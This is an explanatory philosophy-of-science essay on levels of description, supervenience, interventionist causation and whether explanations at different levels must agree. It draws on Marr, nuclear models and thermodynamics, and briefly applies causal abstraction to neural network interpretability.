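# Consistency between levels of description, and how causal claims correspond across them

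## What is a level of description, and what is a causal claim?

A level of description is a choice of variables and vocabulary for describing a system. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by its temperature, pressure and density, or by the position and velocity of every molecule. The more detailed description is called the micro-level (or low-level) description, and the less detailed one the macro-level (or high-level) description. Brains, computer processors and large neural networks can also be described at several levels. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether two descriptions of the same system have to agree, whether they differ only in how much detail they give, and what it takes for a claim about causes in one to correspond to a claim about causes in the other. Causal abstraction, the mathematical theory of how causal claims correspond, is newer, and researchers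 now use it to study the internal workings of AI models.

### One machine, three descriptions

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), explained levels with a supermarket cash register. What the register does is add. Marr used the name computational level for an account of what a device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. For the register, the "why" comes from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the cost back to zero. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr concluded that they define addition, which is therefore the operation a register ought to perform. (They do not quite single it out. A register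 whose total rolled over to zero at 100 would satisfy all four.)

An account at the algorithmic level specifies how the numbers are written and a procedure for working on them. With decimal numerals, the usual procedure starts from the right. To add 47 and 38, the register adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, for a total of 85. Binary numerals require different steps. The choice of numerals also affects what is easy to see, since powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, where 37 is written as 100101. Several procedures may work for the same numerals, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors in the data.

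The implementational level covers the wheels, wires or transistors that carry out the procedure. A child who adds two numbers on paper, carrying digits from right to left, may follow the same algorithm as a cash register on different hardware. Marr also gives the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

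Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms more convenient than others but still leaves a wide choice. Marr inferred that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of the levels. For example, the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation for the flipping must be a neural network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an account that never mentioned the two equally plausible solid shapes the drawing could depict.

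McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that Marr's levels are three kinds of question one can ask about any level of a system, rather than a count of the levels it has. The questions are how the procedure itself runs, what it contributes to the larger system, and what carries out its elementary steps. A system can have more than three levels. The same computer can be described in terms of logic gates, machine code, the Lisp program it is running or the accounting job it is doing. Another program may carry out a procedure's elementary steps. For example, a Lisp program can contain an instruction to take the first item from a list without specifying how the machine stores lists. Marr's own earlier work gives this reading some support, since Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels, with a separate one for committing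 an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

McClamrock also noticed that moving to a higher level often both coarsens the description and introduces terms that refer to context. One change can occur without the other. The same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, so calling it a choke adds information about its surroundings without grouping any parts together. Higher-level descriptions also idealise. An adder that overflows only at astronomically large numbers is still an adder for all practical purposes, whereas one that overflows above 7 probably is not. McClamrock doubted that any general rule determines how far a system can depart from the ideal and still fit the description.

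### Other things called levels

People also use the word "level" for several other rankings, which are easy to confuse. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), distinguished the uses by what sort of item each one ranks and what puts one item above another. On Craver's reading, Marr's levels are different ways of describing the same thing. For example, the same cash register can be described as adding numbers, as carrying digits, or as an assembly of wheels.

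Levels of composition rank wholes above their parts. Craver is mainly interested in a stricter version, levels of mechanisms, in which a part counts only if it contributes to what the whole is doing. For example, when a rat learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus, a brain region, forms a kind of map of the maze. Connections between nerve cells strengthen as part of forming the map, and certain receptor molecules open as part of that strengthening. This ranking is local, so a hippocampus and a filtering unit in the kidney can't be ranked against each other, because neither is part of the other.

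The difference between description and composition affects what we can infer about the whole. A single grain is part of a sand pile, and the pile's mass can change while that grain stays the same. All the grains in their arrangement are the pile under another description, so their masses determine the pile's mass.

Others rank sizes or whole sciences. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam divided the world into six layers, each with its own branch of science: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists problems with this scheme, including that cognitive neuroscience spans several layers and that blood, nominally a tissue, contains water and vitamins that are not inside cells.

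Questions about agreement and causal correspondence concern levels of description. Composition is relevant because the variables of a detailed description often belong to parts (molecules, nerve cells, the units of a network), while those of a coarse description belong to the whole. Whether levels of description match levels in reality is a separate question. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), the philosopher Christian List built a single formal framework for both kinds of level, partly to ask how they relate.

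### Supervenience and multiple realisation

Macro-level properties supervene on micro-level ones when no difference at the higher level is possible without a difference at the lower one. Two samples of gas that match molecule for molecule, in mass, position and velocity, cannot differ in temperature. For a gas of single atoms such as helium the dependence is simple:

$$\text{average kinetic energy per molecule} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,k\,T$$

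where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant of nature. Anyone who has the motions can work out the temperature, but nobody can work backwards. In a toy gas of four molecules, energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 units average 3, and so do energies of 3, 3, 3 and 3. The case in which many different low-level states count as the same high-level state is multiple realisation. In mathematical terms, supervenience means that a function leads from micro-states to macro-states, and multiple realisation means that the function is many-to-one.

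The definition includes the word "possible" because supervenience is more than a regularity that happens to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco landscape molecule for molecule. The copy must also match the original in its arrangement of colours and shapes, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Its auction price can differ, because price depends on who painted the picture, which is a fact about history rather than a physical property of the canvas. Donald Davidson introduced the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970 to express how mental characteristics depend on physical ones.

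Supervenience is still a fairly weak relation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a pattern of covariation between properties, and philosophers worried early on that such a pattern might only be a sign that one thing determines another, rather than the determining relation itself. For example, the electrical and thermal conductivities of metals vary together by a law of physics, so each supervenes on the other, but neither is a higher-level description of the other.

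Philosophers usually use "multiple realisation" for larger differences than a rearrangement of molecular energies. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the philosophy of mind in 1967, using pain as his example. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single physical-chemical state that could be identified with it. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to psychology, economics and the other sciences above physics. Temperature shows the same pattern without the controversy about minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma, it is something different again because the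 molecules have broken up, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 by proposing that such identities hold within particular domains. Later philosophers took temperature as a model case, with "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" being true of gases.

None of this dependence is causation. Craver repeats a story about an old cookbook that said a microwave oven excites the molecules of a soup, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. The cookbook mistakenly treated the molecules' motion as an earlier cause of the soup's temperature. The oven causes the warming, and the energy of the molecules' motion constitutes the temperature.

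### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. Suppose that a heater on a timer warms a sealed bottle of gas. Let $X$ be the number of minutes for which the heater runs and $Y$ the final temperature of the gas in degrees Celsius:

$$X = 5, \qquad Y = 2X + 20$$

The 5 is the number of minutes set on the timer, the 20 is the room temperature, and each minute of heating adds 2 degrees. If no one intervenes, the gas ends at 30 degrees.

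An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the rule that normally determines it. To intervene on $X$, we replace $X = 5$ with $X = 10$ and keep the rule for $Y$, so the temperature becomes 40. To intervene on $Y$, we replace its rule with $Y = 50$, as when somebody puts the bottle in hot water, and $X$ stays at 5. Ordinary algebra doesn't capture this asymmetry, because it lets us rearrange $Y = 2X + 20$ into $X = (Y - 20)/2$ even though hot water does not turn the timer's dial. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first intervention as $do(X = 10)$. Intervening this way assumes that each rule describes a separate mechanism, which can be disrupted from outside without affecting the others.

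Under the interventionist idea of cause, which builds on this, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea in a 2003 book and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. In the example, heating time causes temperature, but not the reverse. The model also gives the size of the effect, as the difference between the values of $Y$ under two settings of $X$. Heating for 10 minutes instead of 5 adds 10 degrees.

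Causation in this sense goes beyond correlation, and the standard illustration is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together although neither causes the other. With invented figures, suppose that pressure is low on 30 days in 100, that the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and that storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. A storm then follows 80% of low readings, against 31% of days overall. Now push the needle to "low" by hand every morning. Storms still come on 31% of days:

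$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.80, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.31$$

Here a record of the air pressure would expose the mistake. Sometimes observation of every variable in the model is not enough. Take three measured quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, with $U$ and $V$ standing for unmeasured influences:

- Model A: $Y = 2X + U$ and $Z = X + 3Y + V$
- Model B: $Y = 2X + U$ and $Z = 7X + W$, where $W = 3U + V$

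Model B comes from substituting the rule for $Y$ into model A's rule for $Z$, so the two models have exactly the same solutions and predict the same correlations among $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. They differ only in what they predict about interventions. If someone raises $Y$ by one unit and leaves $X$ alone, $Z$ rises by 3 in model A and does not change in model B. On the interventionist view, the correct causal model is the one that correctly predicts the effect of this intervention, however well both models fit the data so far.

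For Woodward, a change to $X$ counts as an intervention only if the outside influence producing it alone fixes the value of $X$, affects $Y$ only through $X$, does not itself result from something that affects $Y by another route, and leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were. A drug trial without a placebo group can break the second condition, because being given a pill may help patients recover even when the drug does nothing. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the barometer needle breaks the third, because air pressure also affects storms. The needle's position will then still predict storms, even though it doesn't cause them.

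An intervention need not be a human action, or even practically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon. The listed requirements for an intervention are themselves causal, so interventionism cannot define causation in non-causal terms, as Woodward accepts. An experimenter can still find out whether $X$ causes $Y$ without knowing the answer in advance, by relying on other causal facts (about the pill, the needle, the dial).

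The definition does not restrict variables to a particular size or level of detail. Temperature and pressure are variables, and so is the velocity of a molecule, so causal claims can be made at any level of description. However, as Craver points out, nobody can change a property of a whole without also changing whatever it supervenes on, so any intervention on a gas's temperature is also an intervention on its molecules. And because many molecular states share a temperature, setting the gas to 300 kelvin does not determine which of those states results. Formal maps between causal models have to specify which interventions at one level correspond to which interventions at the other.

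### Neural networks as systems with levels

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by weighted links. Each unit's activation is a number that depends on the weighted sum of the activations of the units that feed into it (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Training adjusts the weights until the network gives suitable outputs for its inputs. Engineers usually arrange the units in layers, so that each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. A large language model is such a network with billions of weights or more, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

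The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a list of $n$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space. Researchers can then describe the network in terms of features instead of single neurons. A feature is something meaningful that the network represents, such as the edge of an object in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The feature's strength is then how far the point lies along that direction. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 4, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) has strength 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Both features depend on both neurons, which is one reason why a list of what individual neurons respond to can be a poor guide to what the network represents.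 A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out part of the computation. These components are typically features in successive layers and the weights that link them.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) applied Marr's scheme to neural networks. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb" is at the algorithmic level, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is at the implementational level. Griffiths and colleagues, who are interested in human thought, instead put the processes inside neural networks at the algorithmic level and use logic and grammar to describe the problem at the computational level. The two assignments need not conflict if McClamrock is right that Marr's levels are questions one asks relative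 to a chosen layer.

A trained network also fits the definition of a causal model unusually well. Each activation is a variable, its rule is set by the weights and the neuron's arithmetic, and anyone running the network can read every rule exactly. Interventions are also easy. A researcher can stop the computation at any layer, overwrite one activation or move the whole layer's state along a chosen direction, and then let the remaining layers run unchanged, which is close to impossible in a brain.

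## Must explanations at different levels be consistent with one another?

Two descriptions of one system can conflict. Take the heated bottle of gas, whose final temperature followed the rule $Y = 2X + 20$, so that 5 minutes of heating gives 30 degrees. Suppose a physicist also simulates every molecule in the bottle, averages their energies at the end and gets 34 degrees. The gas can't end at both temperatures, so at least one of the two is wrong. The general argument for consistency spells out this reasoning:

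1. The two descriptions are of one and the same system.
2. Each implies what that system would do under certain conditions.
3. Under any given conditions the system does one thing. (If chance plays a part, each possible outcome has one probability.)
4. So if the descriptions imply incompatible things about the same outcome under the same conditions, at least one of them is false.

Nothing in the argument favours the more detailed description. The simulation might contain a bug.

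The requirement applies only where both descriptions imply something about the same outcome, because they can't conflict anywhere else. In *Levels of Explanation*, an essay collection they edited, Robertson and Wilson (2024) compare explanations of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations, since it is very unlikely that both started the same fire. But a lightning strike is compatible with the effect of climate change on extreme weather, and someone who wants to understand the fire may need both. Comparing descriptions also requires translating between them. The simulation has no variable for temperature, so the physicist had to compute the temperature from the molecules' energies. Most useful descriptions are approximate, so a gap of 4 degrees is a problem only if both should be more accurate than that.

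Scientists in different fields have demanded this consistency. Marr also used the bottle of gas as an example. Physicists describe the gas with thermodynamics rather than one equation per particle, but they try to show that the microscopic and macroscopic descriptions are in principle consistent. Marr wanted the same for nervous systems and computer programs, with explanations at different levels linked "at least in principle, into a cohesive whole", even where linking them in full detail is impractical.

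In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) say that causal models of the same system should ideally agree about the effects of interventions. In their cautionary example, some experiments found that raising total blood cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The paper's explanation is that one kind of cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL adds 2 points of risk and each unit of HDL removes 1. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL then adds 20 points of risk, while a diet that adds 10 units of HDL removes 10 points, though both raise total cholesterol by 10 units. Raising total cholesterol by a given amount therefore has no single effect on risk, and the conflicting results were a sign that researchers had chosen a bad variable.

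He et al. call for explanations of neural networks to be consistent across Marr's levels, and treat an inconsistency as a reason to investigate. For example, researchers might think that a language model chooses a verb to match the nearest noun. That algorithm would produce "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". If the model reliably continues with "are", the researchers have the wrong algorithm.

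### Three strengths of the demand

People who ask for consistency may mean any of three things:

- **Non-contradiction:** the descriptions never imply incompatible things about the same outcome under the same conditions.
- **Mutual constraint:** what researchers learn at one level narrows down what could be true at the other.
- **Derivability:** someone with the lower-level description and unlimited computing power could work out the higher-level one.

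The argument establishes that two true descriptions cannot contradict each other. Where they overlap, they also constrain each other, because a fact established at one level rules out every account at the other level that implies the opposite. How much this rules out varies a lot. If a cash register adds correctly, its wiring cannot lose the carried digits, but an enormous number of designs remain possible. He and colleagues describe constraints in both directions. The problems that a system's environment sets narrow the search for its algorithms, and its hardware limits which algorithms it can run.

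Consistency between two descriptions does not make either derivable from the other, since they can agree about everything they both cover without either containing the other. Supervenience helps a little, because if the present state of the molecules fixes their later state, and that state fixes the later temperature, then the present state fixes the later temperature. But this gives one outcome for one exact starting state, while a higher-level law covers every starting state that fits the same macro-level description. Deriving the law therefore means showing that all of those states, or nearly all, lead to the same macro-level result. Total cholesterol fails this test. It supervenes on LDL and HDL, yet two patients with the same total can face different risks. Supervenience alone therefore does not guarantee that there is any higher-level law to derive.

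One can insist that descriptions at different levels be consistent and still have little hope of deriving one from another. He et al. take roughly this position. They expect the levels to agree, but argue that we can learn little about a network's behaviour from lower-level descriptions, much as nobody could find the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying a single bird.

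### Two models of the atomic nucleus

The philosopher Margaret Morrison made the atomic nucleus a standard example of a system with inconsistent models. A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. The liquid-drop model, from the 1930s, treats it as a drop of incompressible liquid with a surface tension. Somà (2018), in *From the liquid drop model to lattice QCD*, gives the formula that Weizsäcker and Bethe based on this picture in 1935. It estimates the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart:

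$$B = c_1 A - c_2\,A^{2/3} - c_3\,Z^2 A^{-1/3} - c_4\,(N-Z)^2 A^{-1} - \delta\,A^{-1/2}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of protons, $N$ the number of neutrons and $A$ their sum. The first term grows with the drop's volume. The second corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The other terms account for the electrical repulsion between protons, any imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the pairing of nucleons. Physicists fit the constants to measured nuclei. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, the model can also explain why some nuclei split spontaneously and estimate the energy barrier to splitting.

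In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost independently in an average force field that the others produce. Nucleons fill energy levels as electrons do in an atom, and a nucleus is especially stable when its nucleons exactly fill the levels below a large gap. In 1949, Goeppert-Mayer and Jensen got the gaps in the right places by adding a term for how a nucleon's spin lines up with its orbit.

These pictures seem incompatible. Molecules in a liquid constantly jostle their neighbours, whereas nucleons in the shell model hardly disturb one another. The drop is also a classical object, while the nucleus is a quantum one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, Morrison counted more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible, and argued that each accounts only for particular kinds of evidence. Morrison was criticising perspectivism,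 Ronald Giere's view that a scientific claim is true only from within a perspective, such as that of a particular model. Since the nucleus is not a classical fluid, Morrison saw no difference between calling the drop model true from its own perspective and calling it a useful tool for calculation.

The models do make contradictory predictions about at least one quantity. Apart from its pairing term, the drop formula varies smoothly with the numbers of protons and neutrons, but measured binding energies do not. Somà shows that their deviations from the formula peak at 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 neutrons, the "magic numbers" at which shells are full. The formula is wrong about these details, but physicists kept it for the overall trend and added a correction for shells. *Liquid-Drop and Independent-Particle Models Revisited* (2008) quotes a report of one such fit, in which the four constants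 for the drop could be set almost independently of the three for the shells.

In many other cases, physicists use different nuclear models for different experiments. *Models of the Nucleus* lists fission and scattering for the drop model, and nuclear decay and the excitation of single nucleons for the shell model. It argues that the models contradict each other about things (objects, structures, substances) but agree about the processes that experiments probe. This view restores consistency, but only by withholding belief in the parts of each model that conflict.

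The puzzle about independent motion took longer to resolve. In 1973, Baranger wrote in *The present status of the nuclear shell model* that theorists were "still wondering why it works". Nucleons in a nucleus are about as far apart as the range of the force between them, so they would be expected to collide constantly. Somà gives two reasons why the model works. Nucleons obey Fermi statistics, under which no two identical nucleons can occupy the same state, and they travel a long way through nuclear matter before scattering. These reasons are connected, since most collisions would push a nucleon into a state that another already occupies. *Emergence* adds that the particles in the shell model are better understood as quasiparticles, which behave like nucleons but include much of the influence of their surroundings. Nucleons can therefore interact strongly while quasiparticles interact weakly,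 without contradiction.

In *Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles*, Sun, Ekström and colleagues (2024) computed both the binding and the rotation of nuclei from one set of forces between nucleons. Binding energies run to hundreds of MeV (million electronvolts), while the rotation of a whole nucleus can involve a fraction of one MeV. In magnesium-34, the lowest-energy rotation has only 0.26% of the binding energy. For neon isotopes with 20 to 30 nucleons, the calculations matched the available measurements of such collective motion within their error bars.

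This work also shows how each level can constrain the other. Sun and colleagues started with 100 candidate versions of the forces and weighted them by how well each reproduced two rotational states of neon-24. Measurements of the whole nucleus thus helped determine the forces between its parts. In the other direction, they varied the constants in the forces across millions of values to find which constants affect the shape of the nucleus.

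First-principles calculations for deformed nuclei had reached only light and medium masses, and neon is much lighter than uranium. Still, it is no longer right to say that we don't know whether one account can cover both kinds of behaviour.

The models did conflict over binding energies at the magic numbers, and measurements contradicted the drop formula. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from using the models for different ranges of phenomena, and the incompressible fluid is an idealisation that no physicist takes literally.

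### Reversible molecules and irreversible gases

Thermodynamics poses a different problem, because the macro-level and molecular descriptions are both extremely well confirmed. Its second law holds that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy measures, roughly, how many molecular arrangements fit the macro-level description. If you remove a partition that keeps a gas in the left half of a box, the gas fills the whole box and does not go back.

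Newton's laws have no such direction. If every molecule reversed its velocity, they would all retrace their paths. In 1876, the physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out that this conflicts with the second law. If the gas spreads for a minute and every velocity is then reversed, all of the gas will be back in the left half a minute later, and its entropy will have fallen. The molecular laws allow this fall in entropy, which the second law forbids, so by the argument for consistency at least one of them is false as stated.

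Physicists, following Ludwig Boltzmann, gave up the word "never". Once the gas has mixed, each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, so the probability of finding all $N$ molecules on the left is

$$P = 2^{-N}$$

For 10 molecules this is 1 in 1,024. For $10^{22}$ molecules, roughly the number in a litre of gas, it is 1 in a number with about $3 \times 10^{21}$ digits. Under the amended law, a fall in entropy is overwhelmingly improbable rather than impossible. Nobody will ever notice the difference in a litre of gas, so the strict law can be kept as an idealisation.

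The amended law is consistent with mechanics but does not follow from mechanics alone. Nearly all the molecular states that fit the description of a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to more melting later. Because the laws of mechanics are reversible, nearly all of them also came from a more melted state earlier, which is wrong if somebody has just taken the cube out of the freezer. To get the past right, physicists have to assume that the system started with low entropy. Philosophers call this assumption, when applied to the whole universe, the past hypothesis. Deriving the amended law therefore requires premises about initial conditions and probabilities that Newton's laws do not supply.

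### The case for living with inconsistency

Pluralists think that science needs many approaches and that philosophers ask for too much unity among them. The mildest version is Sandra Mitchell's integrative pluralism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that each model gives accurate but partial knowledge, and that scientists learn about the world by integrating several. Integration still requires consistency, since contradictory models can't be combined as they stand. The encyclopedia therefore treats Morrison's nuclear models as an open problem for Mitchell.

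Nancy Cartwright goes much further, and pictures science as a patchwork of laws, each of which holds only in its own domain. Cartwright borrows an example from Otto Neurath, a banknote blowing across a square in Vienna. Mechanics offers no workable model of where it will land, and Cartwright sees no good reason to assume that mechanics governs the flight anyway. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) reports a 1993 lecture in which Cartwright argued that identifying each individual higher-level event with some physical event is too weak a link between levels, because it ignores the regularities that do exist, while identifying whole kinds of event is too strong, because those regularities have exceptions.

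If Cartwright is right, descriptions at different levels will seldom imply anything about the same outcome, so the argument for consistency would be sound but would rarely apply. The argument also doesn't count against Cartwright's view of derivability, because it doesn't support derivability.

In a chapter of the collection by Robertson and Wilson, Angela Potochnik urges philosophers to abandon levels of explanation. Potochnik complains that no scientist would produce the lower-level explanations in philosophers' examples. Nobody researches the exact atomic structure of a particular square peg to explain why it won't go through a round hole. The alternative explanations that scientists do give usually cite different causes. For example, the scarlet ibis's colour can be explained by the bird's ability to metabolise pigments called carotenoids, by a particular protein that carries carotenoids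 in its blood, or by the fact that bright plumage attracts mates. All three explanations may be correct, and none is a more detailed version of another.

This is a good objection to ranking every explanation on a single scale, but it doesn't affect the requirement that explanations not contradict one another. If chemists found that the ibis's pigment was not a carotenoid, the first two explanations would both be wrong, while the one about mates could still be true.

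Idealisation gives the pluralists their best case. Potochnik stresses in earlier work that scientists deliberately put falsehoods into models to bring out the causal patterns they care about, and that different aims call for different falsehoods. The philosophers behind what became known as the pluralist stance argued in 2006, in a passage Massimi quotes in a review of Stéphanie Ruphy's *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*, that two models may distort the same aspect of a system in different ways and so be inconsistent, and that scientists may still need both. The argument for consistency does not count against this, because it concludes only that at least one of the models is false, which everyone involved already knew.

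Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, suggests that incompatible models can also be used to explore what might exist. Physicists searching for new particles can use many conflicting models to rule possibilities in or out without believing any of them. That seems right for undiscovered particles, but less helpful for the nucleus, which certainly exists. Ross (2025), in a thesis, is more sceptical of pluralism and credits science's success to striving for truth and to friction between approaches. On that view, scientists who became too comfortable with inconsistency would lose a reason to look for mistakes.

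### Explaining why a false model works

Even if nobody believes a model, its success is a fact about the system that needs explaining. The liquid drop model of the nucleus is an example. If every nucleon attracted every other, the binding energy would grow with the number of pairs, so going from 100 nucleons (4,950 pairs) to 200 (19,900 pairs) would roughly quadruple it. Instead, the binding energy stays near 8 MeV per nucleon in medium-mass nuclei, because the nuclear force has a short range and each nucleon mainly attracts its neighbours. Molecules in a liquid also mainly attract their neighbours, so a formula for a liquid drop gets the main trend right even though the nucleus contains no liquid.

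Alexander Franklin, also writing in the volume edited by Robertson and Wilson, uses explanations like this to defend reductionism. Franklin is replying to the "multiscale argument" of Robert Batterman, Julia Bursten and Mark Wilson, who point out that many successful models combine several scales. Bursten's example is a simulation of a tiny crack spreading through a solid. A quantum-mechanical model of the atoms cannot represent the pressure waves and thermal fluctuations that also matter. Batterman adds that simply averaging over small-scale detail often gives wrong answers, because real materials have important structure at intermediate scales.

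Franklin argues that lower-level facts can explain why higher-level variables work, though he agrees that building every model from the bottom up would be a bad method. Such an explanation identifies the processes and structures that make a variable insensitive to the details it leaves out. In a gas, for instance, molecules collide so often that it soon makes no difference which of them started with the most energy, and this is part of why temperature is such a useful variable. Franklin accepts that the project is piecemeal and will never prove reductionism. Each success should make us somewhat more confident in reductionism, and a higher-level model whose success nobody could explain in lower-level terms would count against it.

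This requirement is stronger than mutual constraint but weaker than the derivation of whole theories. The argument for consistency does not establish it, because a success can go unexplained without there being any contradiction. Its support comes from cases such as the gas and the nucleus, where physicists found the explanation.

### Causal thickets

To check whether two descriptions are consistent, we need to know whether they concern the same thing, and in some fields this is unclear. Wimsatt treats levels as the orderly case, in which the parts at one level are wholes at the level below. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are not related in this way. Wimsatt calls them perspectives, because each divides an organism differently and the divisions cut across one another. It makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the reverse, although a biologist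 may need both to solve a problem.

Each perspective is enough on its own to solve some problems. As systems become more complex, more problems require several perspectives, until it becomes hard to say which perspective a problem belongs to. Wimsatt called this a causal thicket. Researchers studying a thicket disagree about how to divide the system into parts, how to define key terms, and sometimes whether the system can be divided at all. He thought that neurophysiology, psychology and the social sciences mostly study thickets, with only occasional orderly patches.

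Complex systems also contain more connections between levels. Small fluctuations normally average out, but an eye can respond to a single photon, and what an animal sees can change what it does. Micro-level events can therefore produce exceptions to macro-level regularities. This requires nothing immaterial, and Wimsatt remains a materialist.

A system in a thicket still does only one thing under given conditions, so true descriptions of it cannot contradict each other. But it can be hard to tell whether two descriptions are contradictory. If one psychologist counts planning as part of memory and another does not, they may disagree about whether an injury has damaged a patient's memory and both be right about the patient. Wimsatt expected that an unusually large share of the disputes in such fields could be resolved if the different groups wanted to talk to one another and learned how.

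## Do levels differ only in how much detail they give?

On one simple view, a high-level explanation describes the same causes in the same system as a low-level one, and differs only in that it leaves out some details, as a thumbnail leaves out details of the full photograph. This would make agreement between levels easy to understand.

The view that levels differ only in detail combines two claims. The first, containment, is that someone with the complete low-level explanation could get the high-level one by deleting and merging details, without adding any facts. The second, incompleteness, is that the high-level explanation would explain the same thing better if the missing details were restored. Someone can accept containment and reject incompleteness.

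### Psychology as a sketch of the brain

The clearest defence of the view concerns psychology. Psychologists often explain a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, a method philosophers call functional analysis. For example, Sternberg (1969) showed people a list of numbers, waited, and then asked whether a test number had been on the list. People took equally long to answer whether or not the number had been on the list.

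Suppose the list has six numbers and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds (both figures are invented). Someone who stops at the first match takes 140 milliseconds on average (3.5 comparisons) when the number is on the list, and 240 milliseconds (six comparisons) when it is not. Someone who always checks the whole list takes 240 milliseconds either way. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list. This explanation describes steps, comparing and then answering, without mentioning nerve cells.

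Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised, and a functional analysis omits some of the structure. If neuroscientists found out which tissue stores the list and which circuits make the comparisons, they could add these details to Sternberg's account to make it a full mechanistic explanation. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychological explanations describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe.

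Critics point to differences between psychology and neuroscience. According to *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020), the two sciences' models come from different theoretical frameworks, use different basic terms, account for different experimental results and face different tests. These differences make the models hard to combine, but they don't show that the models have different subjects. Optical and radio astronomers also use different methods, but they can study the same galaxy.

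Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends a narrower version of Piccinini and Craver's argument. A comparison requires something that does the comparing, so a complete account of a particular act of remembering has to include the objects involved. But many explanations only address why one thing happened rather than another. Mentioning the poison is enough to explain why Socrates died rather than lived. Similarly, saying that people check the whole list may be enough to explain why they take as long when the number is on the list as when it isn't. Rumana therefore restricts the argument to explanations of single events that don't contrast the event with an alternative.

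### Gaps and abstractions

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver argue that to explain how a system does something, a model must reveal some details of the underlying mechanism. It doesn't have to include all of them, and adding more doesn't automatically improve it. Citing earlier work by Craver and David Kaplan, they reject the view, which critics often attribute to mechanists, that more detail always makes a better explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also points out that an "ideally complete" explanation will often be very unwieldy, so scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details.

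In a 2016 paper, Worth Boone and Piccinini went further and argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out. They distinguished several kinds of abstraction, which can be illustrated with a transistor in an adding circuit. An engineer can treat the transistor as one component and ignore its atoms. They can also consider only some of its causal powers, such as its ability to switch a current, and ignore the heat it gives off, or describe its connections without giving its exact position on the board.

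None of these omissions is a gap in the explanation of how the circuit adds. Not knowing what switches the transistor on would be a gap, and filling it would improve the explanation. Piccinini and Craver's word "sketch" suits an explanation with gaps, but not one that omits only what makes no difference. Mechanists who accept this kind of abstraction have therefore already given up the general claim that higher-level explanations are incomplete.

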